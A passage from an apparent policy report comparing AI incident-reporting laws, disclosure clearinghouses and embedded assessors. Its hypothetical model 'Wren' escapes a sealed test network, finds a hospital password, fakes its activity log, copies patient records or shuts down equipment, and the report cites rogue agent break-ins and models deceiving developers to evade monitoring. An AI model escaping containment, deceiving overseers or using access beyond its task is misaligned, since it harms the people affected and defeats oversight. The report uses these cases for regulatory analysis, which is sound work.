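Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm from AI (quoted in Duball).

Competition between developers is the main reason to doubt an unenforced promise. A rich company can easily afford to hire an auditor, but following the auditor's advice is much harder when the auditor wants another month of checks and a rival is launching next week. Early cooperation is supposed to help in that situation, which is also when a company has the most to gain by breaking its word.

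A broken promise might still have consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised audits it never carried out could face FTC action. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would catch misuse of AI. The task force has sounded tougher, telling developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the June export controls, companies will take that warning seriously, but they can't tell from the accord what would count as a failure or how it would be punished.

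Defenders of the accord reply that pledges are fast and flexible. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei, who wants binding rules, also called it a start. If the companies meet the first deadlines, all six will have external auditors 93 days after signing. Congress was at an impasse over AI and could hardly have passed a law in that time. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and keep one approach across countries with different laws. A company that isn't worried about legal risk can also concentrate on what works.

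The argument about speed is good for steps a company can finish in a few months and announce, but weaker for lasting obligations. More than a year after most companies had signed the 2023 commitments, the majority had published no evidence that they were protecting their models' weights as promised.

The pledges' flexibility has let companies weaken their safety frameworks, but it has also let the White House ask for more. The White House cited the accord when it demanded incident reports in October, although none of the accord's four layers mentions them. A government working from a statute might have needed months to add that duty. But a company that agreed to audits and then faced a reporting duty may examine the next pledge more carefully before signing.

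The accord's most useful contribution to routine cooperation may be the people it puts in place. By January, each of the six companies should have a safety team and an outside auditor who know how its models misbehave and which controls have failed. Government testers could learn a great deal from them. The 2023 commitments included a promise to share such information, though they created no comparable roles. The 2026 accord omits that promise, so the government will learn what an auditor has found only if the company decides to pass it on. Adding a sentence that lets auditors send serious findings directly to CAISSI would cost the companies little money.

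## Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Under the White House accord, each company decides what to tell the government about its models, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to a public office by a deadline. These laws have large gaps, and California officials concluded that even the July break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

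### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
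- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

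Everything on the list except deception by a model requires actual harm. If a foreign state copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. One of Wasil and colleagues' three emergency scenarios begins with this kind of theft.

The company must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

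Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only these companies can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller developer must report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*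 (2026).

New York also creates something close to a standing channel. Every large developer must register with the office, renew its registration every two years, and name three contacts who can answer questions from government. The companies pay the office's running costs through a compulsory charge. Because they can't withhold the money if they dislike what the office does, this arrangement carries less risk of capture than the accord's, in which each company picks its own auditor.

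The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

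The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
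|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets |
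| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect such a company's decisions, but a state lawsuit for hiding an incident might.

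### One near miss under three laws

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model, Wren, on hacking exercises inside a sealed network. Wren gets onto the internet and finds a hospital's password that someone had left in public code. An engineer notices and cuts the connection seconds before Wren would have logged in.

The company would not have to report this anywhere. In California and New York, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception can also be reportable there, but Wren did not deceive anyone. The EU would not require a report because nobody suffered harm and Wren never entered the hospital's systems. The company might mention the episode in its next quarterly summary to California, but the law requires that document to summarize its risk assessments, not list events.

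Small changes to the story produce different answers:

| What happens | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer stops Wren in time | No report | No report | No report |
| Wren also fakes its activity log to hide what it is doing | Possibly, within 15 days | Possibly, within 72 hours | No report |
| Wren logs in and copies patients' records | No report | No report | Probably, within 5 days |
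| Wren shuts down equipment and a patient dies | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if others are in danger | Within 10 days, or 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

The company might have to report the faked log, but it would first have to decide whether the log showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Data-protection law might require somebody to report the copied records, but probably to a different office, which may know little about AI.

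The break-in at Hugging Face was most like the case of the copied records. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, and now says that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

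Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law a month after the incident. It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request may still be sound, even though a company that has just had an embarrassing incident has obvious reasons to want rules that also bind its competitors. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

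### Models that never leave the company

Wren was unreleased, and all three laws are weaker for models that only their developer uses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the three laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. It argues that internal models can be riskier than released ones because companies often run them with fewer safeguards and let them change code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

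Kwon and Casper found three kinds of gap. The first is uncertainty about when the rules apply. Large developers in California and New York must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers a model that a company uses internally, because it applies to systems put into service for the provider's "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that a model used to speed up commercial AI development would qualify.

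Developers also change internal models with no release date to prompt a new assessment. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and give it new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, it has nothing new to disclose until the next quarterly summary, even if together they have made the model much more capable. The EU's Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer again decides what is material.

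Officials can't see models that companies use internally but haven't released, and this is the hardest gap to close. Customers, researchers and journalists soon find the faults in a released model, but outsiders learn about an internal one only if the company or an employee discloses it. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. The EU receives detailed model reports only for models on the market. For other models it mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures.

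Kwon and Casper worked from legal texts. They could not study how officials used SB 53 because it had been in force for less than a month. The later Hugging Face break-in supports their concern, though, because the main model involved was an unreleased prototype.

The quarterly summaries would be more useful if officials told companies what to put in them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) suggests asking how long internal models usually work without a person steering them, what share of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool its own monitoring. An official who received the answers every 90 days could at least notice if people were reviewing less of the work.

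### Deciding beforehand what counts

California's definition leaves a company to interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" after something has gone wrong, when it has the strongest reasons to interpret the phrase narrowly. Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes making more of that judgement beforehand. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* sets out a three-phase legal regime for the United States.

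Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The case might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person without hacking experience to attack the electricity grid. Any later event that weakens one of its claims is an incident. If the company discovers that such a person has used the model to attack a substation, it doesn't have to debate whether the event was serious enough to count as an incident.

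In the rapid response phase, the developer alerts a government agency within 24 hours, through named contacts and a phone line staffed day and night. The agency coordinates any emergency action. Once the immediate danger is over, the agency can investigate the cause, using the model and the relevant records. It can then order every developer with the same weakness to fix it.

Ortega illustrates this process with an imaginary case. A criminal uses a model to write convincing fake emails to employees of an electricity grid. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that nobody could get past the model's safeguards. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering the emails, and the agency warns the grid and passes the criminal's details to the police. Twenty days later, the agency starts an investigation and finds a new way around the safeguards. It then requires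 all developers to test for that method before releasing a model.

The definition covers near misses much better than California's does. If Wren's developer had claimed that its test network was sealed, Wren's escape would have disproved the claim, whether or not anyone was hurt. But Ortega's regime applies only to publicly released models, so it would not have covered Wren either. He notes that companies could write such documents for internal models too, which seems well worth doing after the events of 2026.

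Ortega also acknowledges that, under his definition, a company that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency review each document before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the arguments about interpretation that the regime was meant to avoid. The agency would also need enough skilled staff to review every document, and Ortega leaves open how it would get them.

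### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. It can therefore ask a company about an incident the company did not report. Neither state's law clearly provides for this.

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that after the agent break-ins the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

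Whether the Act covers this kind of testing may depend on its exemption for research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers told Euronews that the exemption applies. It could well cover the prototype that OpenAI was testing, but the argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same break-in and was already on sale. If the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July to report, since its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July.

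If the lawyers are right, the EU's strict deadlines will not apply to many of the incidents that happened in 2026. Companies would then have a legal reason to describe risky internal work as testing for as long as possible.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to report AI incidents. The White House demanded such reports in October without citing a law that required them.

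In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied. It would require developers to give the Energy Department code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model unless they complied. These requirements go far beyond those of either state. But the ban on release would not affect a model that stays inside the company, and officials could not request material about a model they don't know exists.

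On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own proposal. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the proposal, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for a model that has scored highly on a test of dangerous capabilities but hasn't yet harmed anyone, although preventing such harm is the main reason for testing before release.

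The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a badly drafted federal law could remove California's reporting duty without replacing it. California and New York already have a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports, which is to let companies follow a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict. New York would still get a copy of each report.

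Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether duties make companies less candid

Supporters of reporting laws argue that they guarantee a minimum level of cooperation. A voluntary channel works only while the company is willing to use it, and companies are least willing when they have bad news. A law also helps safety staff, who can point to a deadline when their managers would rather wait. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Some of the worried employees in Wasil and colleagues' scenario could therefore report their concerns with legal protection. New York's law has no such protection.

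*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives another argument for SB 53. Governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. A reporting law produces evidence that can inform later rules, so it partly answers the objection that regulation is premature. This works only if the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and the report calls on California to ensure that it does.

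The opposing worry is that legal duties make companies guarded, and some parts of the laws do seem likely to have that effect. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised and might have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Other companies' lawyers will have noticed, and the safest advice they can give is to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that developers were writing vague frameworks before SB 53 took effect, but the law gives them another reason to do so.

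A report can also reach the people who punish companies. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who sues for penalties. American aviation avoided this problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA.

Confidentiality is a particular problem for near misses. The exemptions from public-records law cover reports of critical safety incidents. If a company volunteered the story of Wren, which doesn't meet the definition of such an incident, the exemptions might not apply, and the company would have to rely on more general protections, such as those for trade secrets. Voluntary reports may therefore get less protection than required ones.

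Keeping reports from the public would not remove every reason for companies to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues think confidential channels can address most worries about competitors, but accept that regulators may still dislike what they read. A company that lets a model change its training code with little human review might prefer not to be asked about it.

There is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and it did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing detailed accounts of incidents that year. But California did not require a report on the best-known of those incidents, and Hugging Face had already made it public. In 2027, California will start publishing yearly anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, and New York will follow in 2028. The summaries may be hard to interpret, since a year with no reports could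 mean that nothing terrible happened or that companies read the definition narrowly.

The two sides are mostly discussing different information. The state laws mainly require reports of disasters, which a company would struggle to hide anyway. Candour matters most for near misses, but the laws don't require companies to report these or clearly protect those that do. The states could keep the duty to report serious harm and also let companies report anything less serious, with guaranteed confidentiality and a promise not to use an honest report to seek a fine. New York's office can already add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for reports of near misses without a new law. The promise about fines would probably have to come from the legislature, because the attorney general decides whether to sue.

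## A proposed clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities

The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU mostly apply after a model has caused harm. If a test shows only that a model could cause harm, the company usually has nothing to report. A June 2024 proposal for the United States, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, would provide an office to receive such results. A dual-use capability is an ability that can be used for both defence and attack, such as finding flaws in software.

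The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and borrows its main idea from cybersecurity, where people who discover a flaw often report it privately so that others can fix it before attackers learn of it. Under the proposed scheme, a finder reports evidence of a dangerous capability, a coordinator checks and ranks the report, and defenders in government and industry act on it.

### From a test result to a repair

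In a hypothetical case, a company runs routine hacking tests on a model halfway through its training. The company's previous model found almost no flaws in the software that runs hospitals' infusion pumps. The new one finds several in an afternoon and writes working attacks for two of them.

Here the company is the finder, though an outside evaluator, a university researcher or a worried employee could also report. The company fills in a standard form covering the tests and their results, the computing power used in training, and the safeguards it plans. The form leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which rivals would most like to steal.

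The coordinator's staff check that the report is credible, send it to the right specialists, and rank it. For the ranking, the team suggested adapting a scheme that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, uses to sort reports of software flaws by the response they need. A small improvement in a known skill might be labelled "Track", while an ability to stop pumps in thousands of hospitals would be labelled "Act".

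The report then goes to a standing working group on cyber threats, which CISA leads. Government testers repeat the company's test, while the company tightens security around the model's weights and limits who can use the model. If hundreds of people could die, the president and the National Security Council are also notified.

Finally, the company helps CISA and the pump makers run the model on other hospital software, the makers write fixes, and the hospitals install them. They need to finish before somebody steals the model or trains a similar one. In the team's own example, which concerns critical infrastructure in general, a hostile country develops an equally capable model a year later, and its attacks have very little effect.

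Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, could handle the flaws in the pumps. Under the 2024 scheme, the government would also learn about the model that found them, and about models that are dangerous in other ways. The proposal's second example was a tool for designing viruses. Defending against a new virus would require better screening of DNA orders and work on vaccines, which would probably take much longer than patching software.

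The coordinator only passes reports on, so if the company wanted to release the model before the hospitals were ready, somebody else would have to stop it. Several of the experts also warned that dangerous abilities can build up through many small improvements, none of which seems worth reporting. They thought the government would eventually need to monitor models continuously.

### Who would run it, and who would have to report

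The team wanted Congress to put the coordinator inside the government and require developers to report. It estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. The $8 million is slightly less than the current budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

It suggested four possible homes:

- the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls and was already receiving test results under President Biden's executive order;
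- the US AI Safety Institute, which would have AI experts and was not part of a regulator, so companies might worry less about reporting to it;
- CISA, which had long exchanged information about cyber threats with companies;
- an Energy Department office with access to the national laboratories and their classified test facilities.

The Bureau looks like a worse choice than it did in 2024 because, since the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, a company reporting a dangerous capability to it would be giving evidence to the office that administers such controls. The institute's successor belongs to the same department, so it has lost some of its advantage too. CISA would suit the hospital case, but its expertise in pathogens is less obvious.

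Another option was a body outside government, like the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which does a similar job for software flaws. Such a body could open without a new law and might hire more easily. The team still preferred a government office, partly because the reports would bear on national security and need strong protection.

If Congress did not require reports, developers could make them voluntarily. The team proposed written agreements in which a company promises accurate information and the agencies promise to keep it secure and use it only for agreed purposes. This would be quicker to arrange than a law, but a company could stop reporting when it had the most to hide. The third option was to continue with the duties in Biden's order, but those duties lasted only seven more months. The team had already doubted the duties' legal basis, a law the government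 had mostly used for limited surveys of the defence industry.

### The companies' own channel

Some developers already warn each other. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, covers only weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", which would include the hacking ability in the hospital example.

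A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its tests or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum said in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer.

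Governments are not part of the agreement. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". xAI and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum, although it intends to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

The Forum has published the categories and the permitted uses. Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details about how the sharing works were public. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that doesn't report a danger breaks any rule.

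The events of July 2026 are not encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may have shared something privately, but if so, it did not prompt Anthropic to search.

### How experts ranked information sharing

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which work would do most to make AI secure. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance.

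The researchers began with five interviews, from which they drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They then calculated:

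cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Before averaging, they converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. One expert changing a rating from 4 to 5 therefore added 90 points to the total, a large effect in a group of 14.

"Information sharing" was also three separate projects that the researchers merged after the scoring:

| Original project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
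|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A permanent organisation for sharing across industry and government | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended procedures for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The intelligence project, in which the government warns the companies, ranked second for importance. A clearinghouse would mostly carry information from the companies to the government. The project most like a clearinghouse, a permanent organisation, ranked seventh for importance and scored poorly for cost-effectiveness. The experts' ratings therefore support better communication in general more than they support the 2024 proposal.

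Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which built the test environments in Anthropic's July incidents. Irregular sells testing and auditing services, which the study recommends. This conflict of interest matters less for information sharing, which the study's disclosure does not link to Irregular's business.

### Why anyone should believe a warning

Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) pointed out that developers had spent years warning about extreme dangers while their business grew enormously. A rival may suspect that such a warning is meant to impress customers or trick competitors into slowing down.

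*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this suspicion mathematically. In the model, two competing AI companies each have a private system that produces evidence of a coming danger. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

One result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Here, both companies wait until the risk is very high before acting, because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose, for illustration, that both would be better off if they both started their safety projects once the risk of disaster reached 20%. A company that starts alone falls behind, so each waits for 60%. If good evidence then puts the risk at 40%, neither acts.

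The other result is that selective disclosure can destroy trust. A company that wants its rival to take a danger seriously may be tempted to share only its most alarming evidence. Suppose a harmless model causes a false alarm in 10% of tests. If a company runs two tests, a harmless model has only a 1% chance of causing alarm in both. If the company runs 20 tests and shares the two worst results, a harmless model has a 61% chance of causing at least two alarms. A rival that can't tell how many tests the company ran therefore has good reason to doubt even an honest warning.

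According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. That condition is demanding for competitors, but the model includes only the two companies and no government. In the 2024 proposal, government testers would repeat the test, so a rival could rely on them instead of trusting its competitor. A government could also order both companies to act, which would reduce each company's fear of falling behind the other, but not its fear of falling behind a third company abroad.

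The hospital case is even easier, because the pump makers can fix their software whether or not a rival believes the warning. The trap matters more for dangers that only developers can reduce, such as losing control of their own models.

Better information does not always help, however. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes another model of an AI race in which companies that can quickly see whether a rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before stopping themselves. When the companies trust each other moderately, more transparency can at first make an early stop less likely, but it helps once detection is fast enough.

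### When a warning speeds up a rival

A rival that fully believes a warning may still respond by speeding up its own research. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a company that can prove a danger is real and a rival that decides, after the warning, whether to speed up. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the company has made progress, since advanced projects produce dangerous results more often.

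In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the first company is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way, it loses 3 by speeding up, plus another 3 from the added risk once it knows the danger is real. Speeding up therefore benefits the rival on balance if the chance that the first company is advanced exceeds 60% (6 divided by 10). Of the companies with dangerous results, 70% are advanced, so if all of them gave warnings, the rival would always speed up.

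But advanced companies lose more when a rival chases them, so they keep quiet more often. As a result, the chance that a company giving a warning is advanced falls to exactly 60%, and the rival speeds up only some of the time. The first column shows outcomes when companies can warn only in public and get a moderate outside reward for doing so. The second adds a confidential channel to defenders, which the rival cannot see and which provides two-thirds as much protection as a public warning.

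| | Public warnings only | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that report a danger | 18% | 31% |
| Other companies that report a danger | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.16 |

The gain is small compared with an overall accident risk of 3.6%, and Ding chose the figures for illustration. The mechanism is still a good argument for a confidential clearinghouse, because advanced companies become more willing to report when their rivals can't see the reports. It is also an argument against large rewards for public warnings. With a larger reward in the same example, the rival always speeds up, and the warnings make an accident more likely.

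Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos Preview along with its warning, so competitors learned about Anthropic's progress directly. Ding says no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is clearer evidence that developers react to news of each other's progress, since OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

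### Leaks, trade secrets and competition law

Ding's result depends on the channel staying confidential. A clearinghouse would hold a list of the most dangerous things that unreleased models can do, which would be valuable to spies and competitors. The 2024 team recommended collecting as little as possible, exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and barring officials from passing on any insight into how a company achieved a result.

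Some reports could put the researchers who make them at legal risk. If a model worked out classified details of a nuclear weapon, a researcher who recorded them might break the laws on nuclear secrets. The law would have to protect people who test for such capabilities in good faith, because otherwise they may choose not to test.

Competition law is a problem mainly when companies deal with each other directly. It restricts agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. A joint promise to pause a dangerous model could count as limiting output. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from lawful cooperation on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what the law allowed.

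One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from prosecution if they cooperate within set limits. US competition authorities set a partial precedent in 2014, when they said that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise competition concerns. But the 2024 team warned that details of a model's abilities may be more commercially sensitive than a list of hackers' methods. The Forum limits sharing to narrow categories of information and restricts how members use it, which is meant to keep them within the law.

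Reporting to a government office avoids much of this difficulty until the office needs to warn other developers. If it asked five companies to check whether their models could attack infusion pumps, four of them would learn that another company's model probably could, and they might guess whose. The office could hide the source better by asking every developer to run new tests each quarter, whether or not it had received a report.

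## Proposals to place independent assessors inside AI companies

A clearinghouse can act only on what people report, and in 2026 developers sometimes took weeks or months to notice what their own agents had done. An embedded assessor could look for such problems directly. Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff, much as resident inspectors work at American nuclear plants.

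### What the assessors would do

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains how independent assessors could work inside AI companies. The assessors would be specialists from outside organisations such as METR, usually with desks in the company's offices. They would have the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their makers intend.

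At a minimum, they would examine how the company controls the AI it uses itself. They would check:

- whether the company monitors everything important that its agents do, and whether somebody reviews the resulting alarms in time;
- whether agents can escape their test environments, or obtain passwords, data and computing power that their tasks don't require;
- whether models pick up bad behaviour during training, since it may no longer be visible by the time training ends.

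The assessors could test the live monitoring system, interview the engineers who run it, sit in on meetings, and read incident reports and board minutes. Comparing these sources helps because the company's written policy might be that staff review every alarm, while the engineer on duty might admit that nobody has time. The company would have to grant requests for further information unless it gave the assessors a specific reason for refusing.

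Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to stay permanently, because a company's models and safeguards change too fast for findings to stay accurate. At least every three months, the assessors would publish a detailed report with their evidence. The company could correct errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to respond, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

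Charnock and colleagues treat telling a government as an extension of this minimum, for serious concerns that the board has failed to deal with, and expect it to be difficult to arrange while companies take part voluntarily. Without this extension, officials would read the quarterly report at the same time as everyone else, possibly with the most useful evidence missing.

### Remote tests and yearly audits

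Most outside testers still reach a model over the internet. With "black-box" access, they can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" and "white-box" access may also let them inspect the model's internal calculations, retrain it, or obtain its weights. But even white-box access covers only the model, so it doesn't show testers which passwords the company has given its AI agents or whether anyone reads the alarms.

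Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the main model involved was an unreleased prototype, which supports the argument.

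*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors look beyond a developer's models and use confidential information to check its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence people can have in the results.

At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At level 2, the auditor needs more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks more fully at risks across the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. They don't think anyone can carry out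 audits at levels 3 and 4 yet.

Assessors who work in a company's offices should find it easier to reach level 2, because they can check what managers tell them against what they see. But working on site doesn't guarantee level 2, because a team that sees only what the company chooses to show it is still relying on the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues would eventually add reviews after major events and automated monitoring between visits, which would come close to embedding assessors. Audits that companies commission may be simpler. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315 in Illinois, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The table compares embedded assessors with this kind of yearly audit and with remote testing before a release.

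| | Remote testing | Yearly audit | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | The model, and whatever else the company can reproduce for testers | Procedures, records and interviews across the company | Live systems, staff and records |
| Speed | Days or weeks before a release | Up to a year after a problem starts | Potentially the same day |
| Cost | Lowest | Moderate and predictable | Highest, since both sides commit staff permanently |
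| Secrecy | Testers learn little about the company, but thieves could steal their login details | Auditors see selected secrets for a limited time | Assessors see the most, but on the company's own equipment |
| Risk of capture | Testers need the company's goodwill for the next model | The auditor wants the company to hire it again | Assessors work beside the company's staff every day |

### A model that nobody releases

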